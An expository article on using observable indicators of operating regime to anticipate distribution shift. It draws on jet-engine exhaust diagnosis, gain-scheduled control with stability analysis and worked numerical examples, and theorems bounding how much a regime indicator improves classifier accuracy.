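# Using known indicators of the operating regime to anticipate distribution shift in deployment

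## Regimes, indicators and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can make the model's answers worse even though the model hasn't changed. Some shifts come with a visible sign, such as a drop in temperature, a change of year, a different group of customers signing up, or an administrator connecting a new tool. If the sign is available when the system has to act, its operators can sometimes work out in advance how well the system will perform under the new conditions and adjust it before it makes mistakes.

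Aircraft engine diagnosis is a simple case because the indicator, outside air temperature, is easy to measure. A worn jet engine burns more fuel for the same thrust and its exhaust runs hotter, so mechanics monitor the exhaust gas temperature (EGT). But according to Airbus' *Prevention of EGT Overlimit Events*, each extra degree Celsius of outside air can also add about 3°C to the exhaust at take-off for the same thrust, depending on the engine type. A healthy engine can therefore run roughly 60°C hotter when it takes off at 30°C than at 10°C. An exhaust temperature that is normal on the hot day would suggest wear on the cold one, so mechanics need the air temperature to interpret it.

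In *Contextual Normalization Applied to Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Diagnosis*, Turney and Halasz applied machine learning to 242 recordings of a single military engine in a test cell. The engine was either healthy or had one of seven implanted faults. They trained on the October recordings, when the weather was warm, and tested on the colder November ones, then swapped the two, because repair software has to recognise in winter a fault that was recorded only in summer. The usual random split would have put both kinds of weather in both sets and hidden much of the difficulty. To correct for the weather, they compared each reading with what a healthy engine would show in the same conditions.

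### Operating regimes and their indicators

An operating regime is a set of conditions under which the relation between inputs, actions and outcomes stays roughly the same. Johansen and Foss (1995), in *Operating Regime Based Process Modeling and Identification*, note that any model has a limited range of validity, and they call the region where a local model is relevant its operating regime. Regimes therefore depend partly on the model. Their example is a chemical reactor, where reaction rates depend strongly on temperature. A linear model of the reactor is good only near one temperature, so several other linear models are needed to cover the rest of the range. If the engineer writes the temperature dependence of the rates into the model, one regime may cover the whole range. The transitions between regimes are usually gradual, though some processes change abruptly, as when a substance changes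 phase. In their experience, a few variables are usually enough to distinguish the regimes.

An indicator is a variable that can be observed when the system acts and that carries information about the current regime. An indicator can improve a prediction when combined with other features even if it is uninformative about the answer on its own. Turney's *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify* calls such a variable a "contextual feature". For example, outside air temperature alone does not reveal whether an engine is faulty, but it affects how a given thrust reading should be interpreted.

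A small table of made-up probabilities in Turney, in *Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features*, gives the idea numbers. Two classes are equally common in each of two contexts, so knowing the context alone leaves the odds at even. Now add a sensor reading of 1. The probability of class 1 becomes 0.53 in one context and 0.30 in the other. Anyone who mixes the contexts together gets 0.44, which is right for neither. The reading is weak evidence for class 1 in one place and fairly strong evidence against it in the other. (Many indicators are less pure than this. A patient's age can change both the meaning of a test result and the chance of being ill in the first place.)

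The regime is often hidden, and the indicator reveals only part of it. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) include in their definitions the assumption that the indicator would add no information about inputs and answers if the regime were known exactly. In one of their tasks, where people label the sentiment of sentences, the regime is the individual annotator and the indicator is a demographic fact such as the annotator's age. Two annotators of the same age can still disagree, and no amount of data about age will remove that disagreement.

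Some indicators are measured or recorded directly, such as air temperature, the date or the list of tools connected to an assistant. Others have to be inferred. A chat service without birth dates can only estimate a user's age from what the user writes. To predict product ratings, Zhu and colleagues use a batch of each reviewer's texts, without the ratings, as the indicator of that reviewer's habits. Turney, in *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, makes much the same distinction between explicit context, which the dataset contains, and implicit context, which is unrecorded but which an analyst may recover by clustering similar cases or from their order of arrival.

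An inferred indicator can be wrong, and the inference can be circular. Turney gives the example of an oral thermometer. Fever and heavy exercise both raise the reading, so a diagnosis that is fairly easy within either context gets harder when the two are mixed. A log of who has been running solves this problem, but a program that guesses who has been running from the temperature itself will mistake fevers for the effects of exercise. Turney makes a milder version of this point about clustering, where the clusters may carry information about the answer as well as about the context.

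### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes, where x is the model's input and y is the correct output.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, P(x), while the relationship between inputs and outputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, hot-day take-offs rise from 20% to 60% of all flights, but an engine with a given exhaust temperature at a given air temperature still has a 5% chance of a fault. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

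The frequency of the answers can also change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this label shift. P(y) changes while P(x | y), the mix of inputs that goes with each answer, stays fixed. For example, if the share of faulty engines rises from 2% to 10%, while 80% of faulty engines and 10% of healthy ones still give a high reading, the chance that a high reading means a fault rises from 14% to 47%. Label shift therefore changes the best answer for a given input, but anyone who knows the new frequency can calculate by how much.

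In posterior drift, the right or most probable answer for the same input changes between regimes, so P(y | x) differs. For example, the same exhaust reading goes with a fault in 5% of hot-day cases and 60% of cold-day cases. Much of the literature uses the names concept shift or concept drift for this. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three-way division to the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants.

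Posterior drift varies in severity. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) sets out a strict version, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same and only the probability of each label given the input changes. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) lets both change, provided that inputs keep the same ranking by how likely they are to mean "faulty". Engines plausibly meet that condition, since a hotter exhaust is more suspicious in any weather and only the threshold for concern changes. Turney's table of probabilities violates it, because the same reading favours class 1 in one context and class 0 in the other, so adjusting a threshold cannot correct for the change.

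The kind of shift a system faces depends on its inputs. If a model's only input is exhaust temperature, the arrival of winter causes posterior drift, because the same reading now calls for a different prediction. If the model also receives air temperature, winter causes covariate shift instead, because each pair of temperatures still calls for the same prediction but pairs with cold air become more common. This difference matters because covariate shift is usually much easier to handle, which is the main reason to use indicators.

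Researchers also name shifts after the variable that indicates them. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), on models that process program code, separates "user shift" (different developers) from "time shift" (different periods), and treats changes in programming interfaces as a form of time shift. Such names do not specify whether the inputs, the answers or the relation between them has changed, and they can obscure a better indicator. If the interfaces changed, the library's version number is closer to the cause than the date is.

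Some shifts cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. An indicator could reveal this shift, provided that someone had already observed what happens when the indicator changes.

### Anticipation and feedback

People use indicators to predict how a fixed system will behave in a regime it is about to enter, or to change the system so that it behaves well there. Engine maintenance involves both. After a take-off at full thrust, the monitoring tool that Airbus describes compares the engine with a performance model, taking the outside conditions into account, and projects the result to the worst conditions. The gap between that projection and the permitted limit is a forecast for the engine as it is. The airline can then act on the forecast by keeping the engine off routes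 with hot or high airports, and the crew can take off with reduced thrust or with the air conditioning off.

Correcting a system's output requires more knowledge than forecasting its behavior. A forecast needs only a record of how the system has behaved under each value of the indicator, while a correction also needs to be right about what would work better. A bad correction can also spoil output that was fine before, whereas a bad forecast misleads whoever reads it. Control engineers have an established method for making such corrections, called gain scheduling, in which a controller looks up its settings from a measured variable.

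The alternative to acting on an indicator is feedback, which waits for an error and then corrects it. For example, Airbus describes an A321 that took off at full thrust on a 30°C day with its air conditioning running. At 90 feet, both engines set off alerts for excessive exhaust temperature. The crew shut one engine down, turned back, restarted it on the way and landed safely. The investigation attributed the event to wear in both engines combined with the warm air, the full thrust and the air conditioning. The last three were known before the aircraft moved, but an interruption in the transmission of engine data had hampered a timely assessment of the wear.

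*Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of chemical engineering teaching slides, describes the trade-off between feedback and feedforward control. Feedback needs very little knowledge of the process and responds to a disturbance from any source, but only after the controlled quantity has left its target. Feedforward acts before a disturbance does harm, but it must measure the disturbance and needs at least a crude model of its effect. In the slides' boiler example, a sudden increase in a plant's steam use quickly upsets the water level in a small drum, so the controller measures the steam flow and adjusts the feedwater without waiting for the level to change. Engineers normally use both methods, with feedback correcting for model errors, measurement errors and unmeasured disturbances.

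Feedback on a learned model's predictions is often slow. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a fraud may come to light only with a later chargeback, a lost subscriber only after a period of inactivity, and a loan default only months after the lending decision. Some of these labels never arrive. An indicator is most useful in these cases because it is available on the first day. But a mistaken belief about the indicator also lasts longest in these cases, because the outcomes that would expose it come late.

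### Four questions to ask of an indicator

Whether an indicator deserves trust in a particular case comes down to four questions.

1. Does it track the regime? A thermometer tracks the weather closely and the calendar only loosely, so a warm day in November defeats anyone who goes by the month. A reading can also move while the regime stays put. In a music-streaming example from Leest and colleagues, recorded listening falls when subscribers lose interest, and it falls in the same way when a failed database join writes zeros for people who are still listening. Lost interest may call for retraining the model, and a failed join for mending the pipeline.

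2. Is its present value within the range seen in training? Using a value that lies between those in the training data is interpolation, and using one outside them is extrapolation. The rule of 3°C per degree shows the danger. At maximum take-off thrust, Airbus explains, manufacturers usually set a point at 30°C of outside air at sea level, above which the engine's computer manages thrust so as to hold the exhaust temperature constant. Someone who fitted the rule on cooler days and applied it at 40°C would expect a reading about 30°C too high, and could pass a worn engine as healthy. A future date is always extrapolation. With several indicators, each value may be familiar while the combination is new: records of hot dry days and cool humid ones say little about a hot humid one.

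3. Does the learned relation still hold? Here the value is accurate and familiar, but it no longer implies what it used to. If an airline swaps in an engine of another type, 15°C of outside air is still 15°C, and the old correction for it may be wrong. Only fresh outcomes, or knowledge of what has changed, will bring this to light.

4. Can the system or another party influence the reading? Nobody can dress up the weather for an engine's benefit. Dive into Deep Learning gives the opposite case, a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender decides by footwear, the applicants all turn up in Oxfords, no more creditworthy than before. The shoes had carried information only as long as nothing depended on them.

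## Gain scheduling: controller settings chosen from a measured variable

Gain scheduling is a method for controlling a system whose behaviour changes with its operating conditions. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Engineers work out suitable gains for several operating conditions in advance, and the controller then uses a measured variable, called the scheduling variable, to look up the right ones. The plant is the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, an engine or a chemical tank.

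Gain scheduling is old and common. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) mentions its use in commercial jet autopilots, which adjust to speed and altitude, and in lines that coat steel strip with zinc, which adjust to strip speed and the position of an actuator. The book describes gain scheduling as open-loop adaptation. The controller still uses feedback to correct the plant's error, but nothing checks whether the gains it looked up work well. The method relies on a fixed relationship between the measurement and the plant's behaviour, and it can fail if that relationship changes.

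### The design procedure

An aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, works by deflecting air. Turning the elevator by the same angle has more effect when the air is dense or the aircraft is fast, and air at 40,000 feet is about a quarter as dense as at sea level. The airflow also behaves differently near the speed of sound. A gain that suits slow flight at high altitude could therefore make the aircraft oscillate in fast flight near the ground.

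Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* divides the usual design procedure into five steps, which look like this for flight control.

1. Choose the scheduling variable. Designers typically rely on physical insight here. Altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) are natural choices for an aircraft. Another is dynamic pressure, which combines air density and speed in one number.
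2. Linearise the plant at several operating points. At each chosen pair of altitude and Mach number, the engineer finds the steady flight condition and replaces the full equations of motion with a linear approximation that holds for small deviations from it. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides, mark four such points for pitch control on a chart of altitude against Mach number.
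3. Tune a linear controller at each point, treating altitude and Mach number as constant.
4. Interpolate between the controllers. Most engineers simply draw straight lines between neighbouring gains and add more operating points until the behaviour in between is acceptable. Leith and Leithead found few theoretical results to support this.
5. Implement the whole as one controller that reads the scheduling variable as it runs. This is more than a formality, because several implementations can agree at every fixed operating point and still behave differently when the variable moves. In work on wind turbines that Leith and Leithead cite, a poor choice of implementation could cancel the entire benefit of scheduling.

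*Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines* (Pakmehr, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2012) shows how much a plant can vary. It linearises a model of a small propeller engine at five points, from idle (7 newtons of thrust) to full thrust (256 newtons). With the controls held fixed, a small deviation in the speed of one of the engine's two shafts dies away about thirteen times as fast at full thrust as at idle. The paper's proportional gains, which multiply the current error, are twice as high at full thrust as at idle.

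Sometimes the scheduling variable makes a table of gains unnecessary. Bernhardsson and Åström consider a tank in which both the mixing time and the transport delay are inversely proportional to the flow through it. If the controller samples at intervals inversely proportional to the measured flow, the flow no longer appears in the sampled equations, so one set of gains works at every flow rate. Johansen and Foss similarly merged several regimes of a chemical reactor into one by writing the temperature dependence into the model.

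### A worked example with a faulty sensor

Suppose that a controller measures an error y at regular intervals and applies a correction of k times y, where k is the gain. The plant responds with strength s, so each unit of correction changes the error by s units:

y(t+1) = (1 − s k) y(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − sk. The error dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so sk must lie between 0 and 2. If the factor is negative, the correction overshoots. Suppose s ranges from 0.5 to 4, as an elevator's effectiveness might between slow flight at high altitude and fast flight at low altitude.

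| Strength s | Factor with k = 1 | Factor with k = 0.25 | Factor with k = 0.8/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 |

A gain of 1 works very well at s = 1 but is unstable at s = 4, where an initial error of 1 becomes −3, then 9, then −27. A gain of 0.25 is safe across the range, but at s = 0.5 it needs 18 steps to bring the error below a tenth of its starting value. The best single gain is k = 0.44, which leaves 78% of the error after each step at both ends of the range. The scheduled controller measures s and sets k to 0.8/s, which leaves 20% of the error after each step at every s and brings it below a tenth of its starting value in two steps.

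If the sensor reads 1 when s is really 4, the controller sets k to 0.8, the product sk is 3.2, and the factor becomes −2.2. The error then changes sign and more than doubles in size at each step. The cautious fixed gain performs better than this everywhere in the range. Mistakes of this kind have contributed to aircraft accidents.

The same condition determines the margin for error. If the reading is r, the gain is 0.8/r and the factor is 1 − 0.8s/r. The loop is stable only while 0.8s/r is less than 2, so it diverges once the true s exceeds 2.5 times the reading. An overestimate, however large, slows this loop but never makes it diverge. For example, if the sensor reads 4 when s is 1, the factor is 0.8. A designer who doubts the sensor can therefore err toward a high reading.

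A slow sensor can do the same damage as a faulty one. If s rises from 1 to 4 after the sensor takes its reading, the next correction uses the same wrong gain of 0.8.

### Why stability at every fixed value is not enough

With an accurate and up-to-date reading, the controller above works however s moves, because every step shrinks the error to a fifth of its previous size. But most plants have several interacting quantities, such as an aircraft's pitch angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. In these plants, the overall deviation can grow for a while before it decays, even when the system is stable. If the scheduling variable moves at the wrong moments, the deviation can keep growing.

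Two stable loops are enough to show this. The example follows one that Michael Branicky published in 1998 and that *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* adapts. Let x₁ and x₂ be two deviations that should both be zero, and let a prime denote a rate of change. At one value of the scheduling variable the plant and its controller obey loop A, and at another they obey loop B:

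Loop A: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

Loop B: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

With x₁ plotted on one axis and x₂ on the other, the state under either loop alone gradually spirals in toward the origin, circling it about once every two units of time. Loop A stretches the spiral along the x₂ axis, so a state that starts on the x₁ axis at distance 1 reaches the x₂ axis at a distance of about 3 before coming back in. Loop B stretches it along the x₁ axis, so a state that starts on the x₂ axis at distance 1 reaches the x₁ axis at a distance of about 3.

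Suppose the scheduling variable selects loop A whenever the state is moving from the x₁ axis to the x₂ axis, and loop B for the other quarter turns. The state's distance from the origin then triples every quarter turn, so after one full circuit it is about 80 times as far out as when it started. With the opposite timing, the state would shrink towards zero much faster than under either loop alone. An engineer who tested each loop separately would see no sign of either result.

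Instability can also arise without sudden switching. In *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans describe a two-variable system whose coefficients change smoothly. With its one constant set to 1.5, the system frozen at any instant would decay like e^(−0.25t), but when the coefficients move, one of its solutions grows like e^(0.5t). They explain that, as with the two loops, each frozen system amplifies some deviations before they decay, and the movement of the coefficients keeps the state in the amplifying phase.

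Bernhardsson and Åström simulate another of Shamma and Athans' examples, this time with a carefully designed controller. The plant is a lightly damped oscillator whose stiffness depends on the scheduling variable. The controller compensates so well that the response to a command is identical at every fixed value of the variable. But when the variable oscillates at twice the plant's average natural frequency, the system becomes unstable. The schedule doesn't cause the instability, since the plant would be unstable under this variation without any controller, but the tests at fixed values didn't reveal it.

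Testing more patterns of movement helps, but even checking every repeating pattern would not guarantee stability. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs four matrices that give a system that is stable under every repeating switching pattern but not under all patterns.

### How slow is slow enough

The traditional advice is to schedule on a variable that changes slowly compared with the plant. Shamma and Athans turned this into a theorem. Suppose that each frozen system, left alone for a time t, multiplies a deviation by at most m·e^(−λt). Here λ is the rate of decay, and m, the overshoot, limits how much the deviation can grow first. Let L be the fastest rate at which the coefficients of the system change. If

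L ≤ (λ − η)² / (4 m ln m)

for some η between 0 and λ, then the moving system still satisfies the same kind of limit, with the slower decay rate η in place of λ.

The proof divides time into short intervals and treats the system as constant within each one. Each interval must be long enough for decay to cancel the overshoot, and short enough that the coefficients barely change before it ends. An interval can meet both conditions only if the coefficients change slowly. If m is 1, deviations never grow, the denominator is zero, and the variable may move at any speed. This matches the single-error example. The theorem limits only the speed of the changes, so the variable may cover a wide range if it moves slowly enough.

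The condition is sufficient but can be far stricter than necessary. For loops A and B, λ is 0.1 and m is about 3.16, so even with η at zero the limit on L is about 0.0007. A steady change from A's coefficients to B's would have to take about 13,000 units of time, or more than 6,000 circuits of the origin. Yet the variable can jump instantly between the same two loops without the deviation growing from one jump to the next, provided it stays at each value for at least 12 units of time. By then, the decay has more than cancelled the worst overshoot.

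Shamma and Athans explain that the theorem is overly cautious because it ignores the direction of growth and assumes the worst case at every moment. Instability requires the growth phases of successive frozen systems to line up in direction, as they did with the unlucky timing above. Leith and Leithead note that more robustness always means a lower permitted speed, so a designer who also wants a margin for modelling errors faces a tighter limit.

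Leith and Leithead report that designers often cite slow-variation results to justify a controller but rarely calculate the limit for their own plant, perhaps because the quantities in it are hard to evaluate. Engineers mostly rely on simulation instead. In *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans (1991) acknowledge that gain scheduling works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but point out that good designs at the individual operating points do not guarantee any property of the overall system, not even stability.

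Another approach needs no limit on how fast the scheduling variable moves. The engineer looks for a single measure of the deviation, something like an energy, that falls under all of the frozen systems. If one exists, no movement of the scheduling variable can make it rise. Pakmehr and colleagues found one for their engine that worked for 20 linearisations, ten at steady conditions and ten in transition. Their theorem also requires those linearisations to enclose every condition the engine can reach, and a sample of 20 makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Loops A and B have no such measure, because switching between them in the right pattern makes them diverge. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (Wang, Tóth and Manchester, 2019) describes an intermediate set of conditions, in which the measure itself changes with the scheduling variable and the designer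 states how fast that variable can move.

### Scheduling on the system's own state

The scheduling variables so far have been external, like the weather, but often the variable is part of the plant's own state or computed from it. Pakmehr and colleagues schedule their engine controller on a combination of the engine's two shaft speeds, which the controller is meant to change. An aircraft's airspeed is also part of its state, but it changes slowly compared with pitch, so a pitch controller can treat it almost as an external variable.

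Designers generally treat the variable as external while they tune the gains and then substitute the measured state when they build the controller. Wang and colleagues show what this substitution leaves out. Take a plant with a single state x and a control input u. For each value of the scheduling variable σ, the plant has a steady state x_e(σ), and holding it there takes an input u_e(σ). The usual controller is

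u = u_e(σ) + K(σ)(x − x_e(σ))

With σ fixed, a small deviation δx changes the input by K·δx, which is what the designer intended. But in operation σ is some function g(x) of the state, so the same deviation also changes σ, by g′·δx. That changes the steady input by u_e′·g′·δx, and it changes the target, which contributes −K·x_e′·g′·δx. The gain K changes as well, but it multiplies x − x_e, which is zero at the steady state, so this has no effect to first order. In total:

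δu = K·δx + (u_e′ − K·x_e′)·g′·δx

Control engineers call the second part the hidden coupling terms. They do not appear in any test at a fixed value of σ, and they can make the loop unstable.

The hidden term can stop deviations from decaying, even in a simple plant. In the plant x′ = −x + u, holding x at any value requires u to equal that value. Suppose the designer picks K = −2, which makes deviations decay like e^(−3t) when σ is fixed. If the controller is scheduled on the state itself, so that σ = x, the hidden term is (1 + 2)·δx, the total is δu = δx, and deviations no longer decay. This happens because the controller sets its target equal to the current state, so it never detects an error to correct.

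MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* gives a subtler example, in which the same plant has the measured output y = tanh(x), which flattens out as y approaches 1. The controller has a proportional part and an integral part, which acts on the accumulated error, and its gains rise with y to compensate for the flattening. The scheduled gain multiplies the error before the controller accumulates it in one version and the accumulated total in the other. The two versions are identical at any fixed value of the scheduling variable.

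The two versions differ when the controller schedules on the measured y. In the second version, the accumulated total holds the plant in place, so the total isn't zero in the steady state. A small rise in y raises the gain on that total, which raises the input and pushes y up further. Linearising the loop gives a damping coefficient of 4/3 − 2y·tanh⁻¹(y), instead of the 4/3 the design called for. The coefficient is 1.15 at y = 0.3 and 0.12 at y = 0.7, and it turns negative just above 0.72, so a slight overshoot beyond 0.7 enters the unstable range. In the simulation by MathWorks, a command to move to 0.7 sends the second version into a lasting oscillation, while the first settles. Both settle if they schedule on the commanded value of y instead.

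Scheduling on the command removes the feedback loop through the indicator, but the plant may not yet have reached the commanded state. Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, analyse scheduling on an external variable, such as the command, and on an internal one. Their results require the variable to change slowly in both cases. They also make precise a second traditional rule, that the scheduling variable should capture the plant's nonlinearities. If the plant is linear in everything except that variable, linearising it leaves no residual error. An external variable that misses the main source of nonlinearity can therefore be a worse choice than an internal one that captures it.

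Designers can also keep the internal variable and implement the controller so that the hidden terms vanish. In the formula above, this requires u_e′ = K·x_e′, which is often hard to arrange directly. Pakmehr and colleagues add a stage that builds up the control input over time, so the controller no longer has to supply a steady value that depends on the schedule.

### Allowing for error in the scheduling variable

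Engineers have two main ways to design for a measurement they do not fully trust. They can leave it out of the schedule and make the controller work for every value the measured variable might take, or schedule on it and make the controller work for every true value consistent with the reading.

Kakavand and Nikoobin (2023) face this choice in *Variable-Pitch Power Regulation of Tethered-Wing Systems* with a wing that generates electricity by pulling on a long tether. Its dynamics depend on the tether's length, the force in the tether and the wing's angle to the wind, which is difficult to measure on soft kites. Their control model varies with the length and force, and they make the controllers robust to uncertainty in the remaining parameters.

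In the worked example, suppose that the reading of s may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. With k = 0.8/r, where 0.8 is the best constant for an error of this size, the factor per step lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the loop is still stable but slower in the worst case. If the reading may be wrong by a factor of 3, the same rule can diverge. Lowering the constant to 0.6 restores stability, but the worst case then leaves 80% of the error at each step, compared with 78% for the best fixed gain, which needs no sensor. Once the reading may be wrong by more than a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, the rule does worse in the worst case than the best fixed gain, even with the best constant.

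The calculation is harder for realistic plants, but the aim is the same. *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) cites designs by Sato and Peaucelle for inexact scheduling parameters, and by Nagamune for controllers that switch between several sets of gains when the scheduling parameters are uncertain. In *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020), the scheduling information comes from experiments on the plant. The controller adjusts to the updated parameter estimates, and the design includes a bound on their remaining error.

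All of these methods need a credible limit on the error. A design that allows for an error of a factor of 2 does not protect against a sensor that freezes at its last value.

Feedback on the controller's performance can catch some of what the limit misses. An adaptive controller compares the plant's behaviour with the predicted behaviour and adjusts its gains accordingly. Landau and colleagues note that some control systems use a schedule for rough changes when operating conditions change and adaptation for fine tuning. In the worked example, a controller that reads s = 1 uses a gain of 0.8, which should reduce the error from 1 to 0.2. If the error is −2.2 instead, the controller can solve 1 − 0.8s = −2.2 to find that s is 4. With the corrected gain, the next error is −0.44. Adaptation therefore corrects the gain only after one bad step, which an accurate schedule would have avoided. With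 a noisy measurement, the correction would take longer.

Adaptation has its own hazards. Landau and colleagues simulate a plant whose natural frequency suddenly drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. An ordinary fixed controller performs badly after the drop. A fixed controller designed for robustness is a little slower before the drop but performs acceptably throughout. Adding adaptation to the ordinary controller restores most of its performance after a transient, but some oscillation remains because the adapted model is simpler than the real plant. Adding adaptation to the robust controller avoids this oscillation and makes the transient smaller. They conclude that the controller should be made robust before adaptation is added. Many systems also have a supervisory level that allows adaptation only when conditions are right.

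### What carries over to learned models

A learned model that changes its behaviour with the date, the user or the available tools is much like a scheduled controller. If the indicator is wrong, the model applies the wrong settings, and the lookup provides no way to detect the mistake. As with a controller, an indicator is worth using only if its errors do less harm than ignoring it and using fixed settings would. Where one kind of mistake is more harmful than the opposite kind, the default should make the more harmful one less likely.

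Tests at fixed values of the indicator also miss some failures of learned models that act repeatedly. An assistant might work well with either of two sets of tools but fail when one replaces the other halfway through a task. Hidden coupling can also occur, for example when a tutoring program estimates a student's ability from recent answers and uses the estimate to set the difficulty of the next questions. Easier questions bring more correct answers, which raise the estimate even if the student has learned nothing. Testing the program separately at each ability level would miss this feedback loop. An indicator that the program cannot affect, such as the student's year at school, avoids the loop but may be a poorer guide to ability.

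A deployed model can become unstable in this way only if its outputs affect its later inputs. A classifier that sorts unrelated photographs with the wrong settings makes the same kind of mistake each time, but one mistake does not make the next one worse.

The numerical guarantees require a plant model. The tolerance of 2.5 came from an equation in which one number, s, captured everything relevant about the regime. Calculating the speed limit requires λ and m, and removing hidden coupling terms requires knowing how the steady state moves with the scheduling variable. Engineers can replace some of this knowledge with data. *Data-Driven Computation of Robust Invariant Sets and Gain-Scheduled Controllers* (2023) uses recorded states, inputs and scheduling values to directly compute gains that keep the plant within safe limits for every model that fits the records. The method still assumes that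 the plant is linear once the scheduling variable is given. Large learned models have no comparably simple structure, so their developers have to estimate how useful an indicator is from how the model performs on data from different regimes.

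## When knowing the regime improves a learned model's predictions

An indicator lowers a classifier's error rate only if it sometimes changes which answer is best. Zhu and colleagues prove this in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* and also bound the size of the gain. The largest gain in their experiments is 41 percentage points, but the training data included every person in that test. When they tested on new people, the gain was about one point.

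### Three error rates

In their framework, each example has an input x, a correct answer y, a hidden regime d and an indicator m that carries partial information about d. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest error rates that any classifier could reach with unlimited data. R_pool is the lowest rate for a pooled model, which sees only x. R_informed is the lowest rate for an informed model, which sees x and m. R_full is the lowest rate for a model that sees x and the regime itself. They are always in this order:

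R_pool ≥ R_informed ≥ R_full

A classifier can ignore extra information, so the best classifier with that information does at least as well as the best one without it.

Take a single input with a yes-or-no answer and two equally likely regimes. In regime A the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, and in regime B with probability 0.2. Across both regimes "yes" has a probability of 0.55, so the best pooled model answers "yes" every time and is wrong 45% of the time. If the indicator reveals the regime, the informed model answers "yes" in A, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and "no" in B, where it is wrong 20% of the time. Its average error is 15%, a gain of 0.30. (This assumes that the indicator is correct. A model that receives the wrong regime can do worse than the pooled one.)

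Most indicators are less reliable than this. Suppose the indicator is right only 80% of the time, and the model has learned how reliable it is. The probability of "yes" is 0.76 when the indicator shows A and 0.34 when it shows B. The best answers are still "yes" for A and "no" for B, but the average error is now 29%, compared with 45% without an indicator and 15% with a perfect one.

When the indicator is less than about 57% reliable, using it doesn't change the error rate, because "yes" is the better answer whichever regime it indicates. It still carries information about the regime, but not enough to change a decision.

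### How large the gain must be

The first theorem turns this into a general rule. Let f_pool(x) be the best answer given only the input, and f_informed(x, m) the best answer given the indicator as well. The margin γ(x, m) is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the runner-up, when both x and m are known. Then

E[γ(x, m) · 1{f_pool(x) ≠ f_informed(x, m)}] ≤ R_pool − R_informed ≤ P(f_pool(x) ≠ f_informed(x, m))

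where E is the average over all cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Cases in which they agree contribute nothing. Where they differ, the pooled model has chosen the runner-up or something even less likely, so the informed model gains at least the margin. It can't gain more than 1 in any case, which gives the upper limit.

In the example with a perfect indicator, the answers differ only in regime B. That regime accounts for half of the cases and has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the gain is at least 0.30 and at most 0.50. When there are only two possible answers, the gain always equals the lower limit, because the runner-up is the only alternative, so the gain here is exactly 0.30.

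Posterior drift alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, both models would always answer "yes" and be wrong 25% of the time. The indicator would still improve the predicted probabilities, which matters if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The gain is also limited when the classes have similar probabilities. In Turney's table of made-up probabilities, the sensor reading makes class 1 the better answer in one context, but only by 0.53 to 0.47, so the indicator can't cut the error for that reading by more than 6 percentage points.

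The second theorem gives a guarantee that depends on just two numbers. Suppose that the margin is at least γ for every input and indicator value. Suppose also that two indicator values, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best answers with probability at least ε. Then

R_pool − R_informed ≥ γε/2

In the example, the smaller of the two margins is 0.6. Two independent draws give different regimes half the time, so ε is 0.5 and the guaranteed gain is 0.15, half of the actual 0.30. The guarantee is lower than the actual gain because ε measures how often two informed answers differ from each other, which can be up to twice as often as an informed answer differs from the pooled one. The guarantee is much closer to the actual gain when one regime is rare. If B made up 10% of cases, the guaranteed gain would be 0.054 and the actual gain would be 0.06.

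A third theorem applies the same reasoning to the difference between R_informed and R_full. An imperfect indicator hurts predictions most where knowing the true regime would change them a lot.

### When one classifier suits every regime

Sometimes the same function of x gives the best predictions in every regime. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier. R_pool and R_informed are then equal, and the indicator can help only by making up for a limitation of the model.

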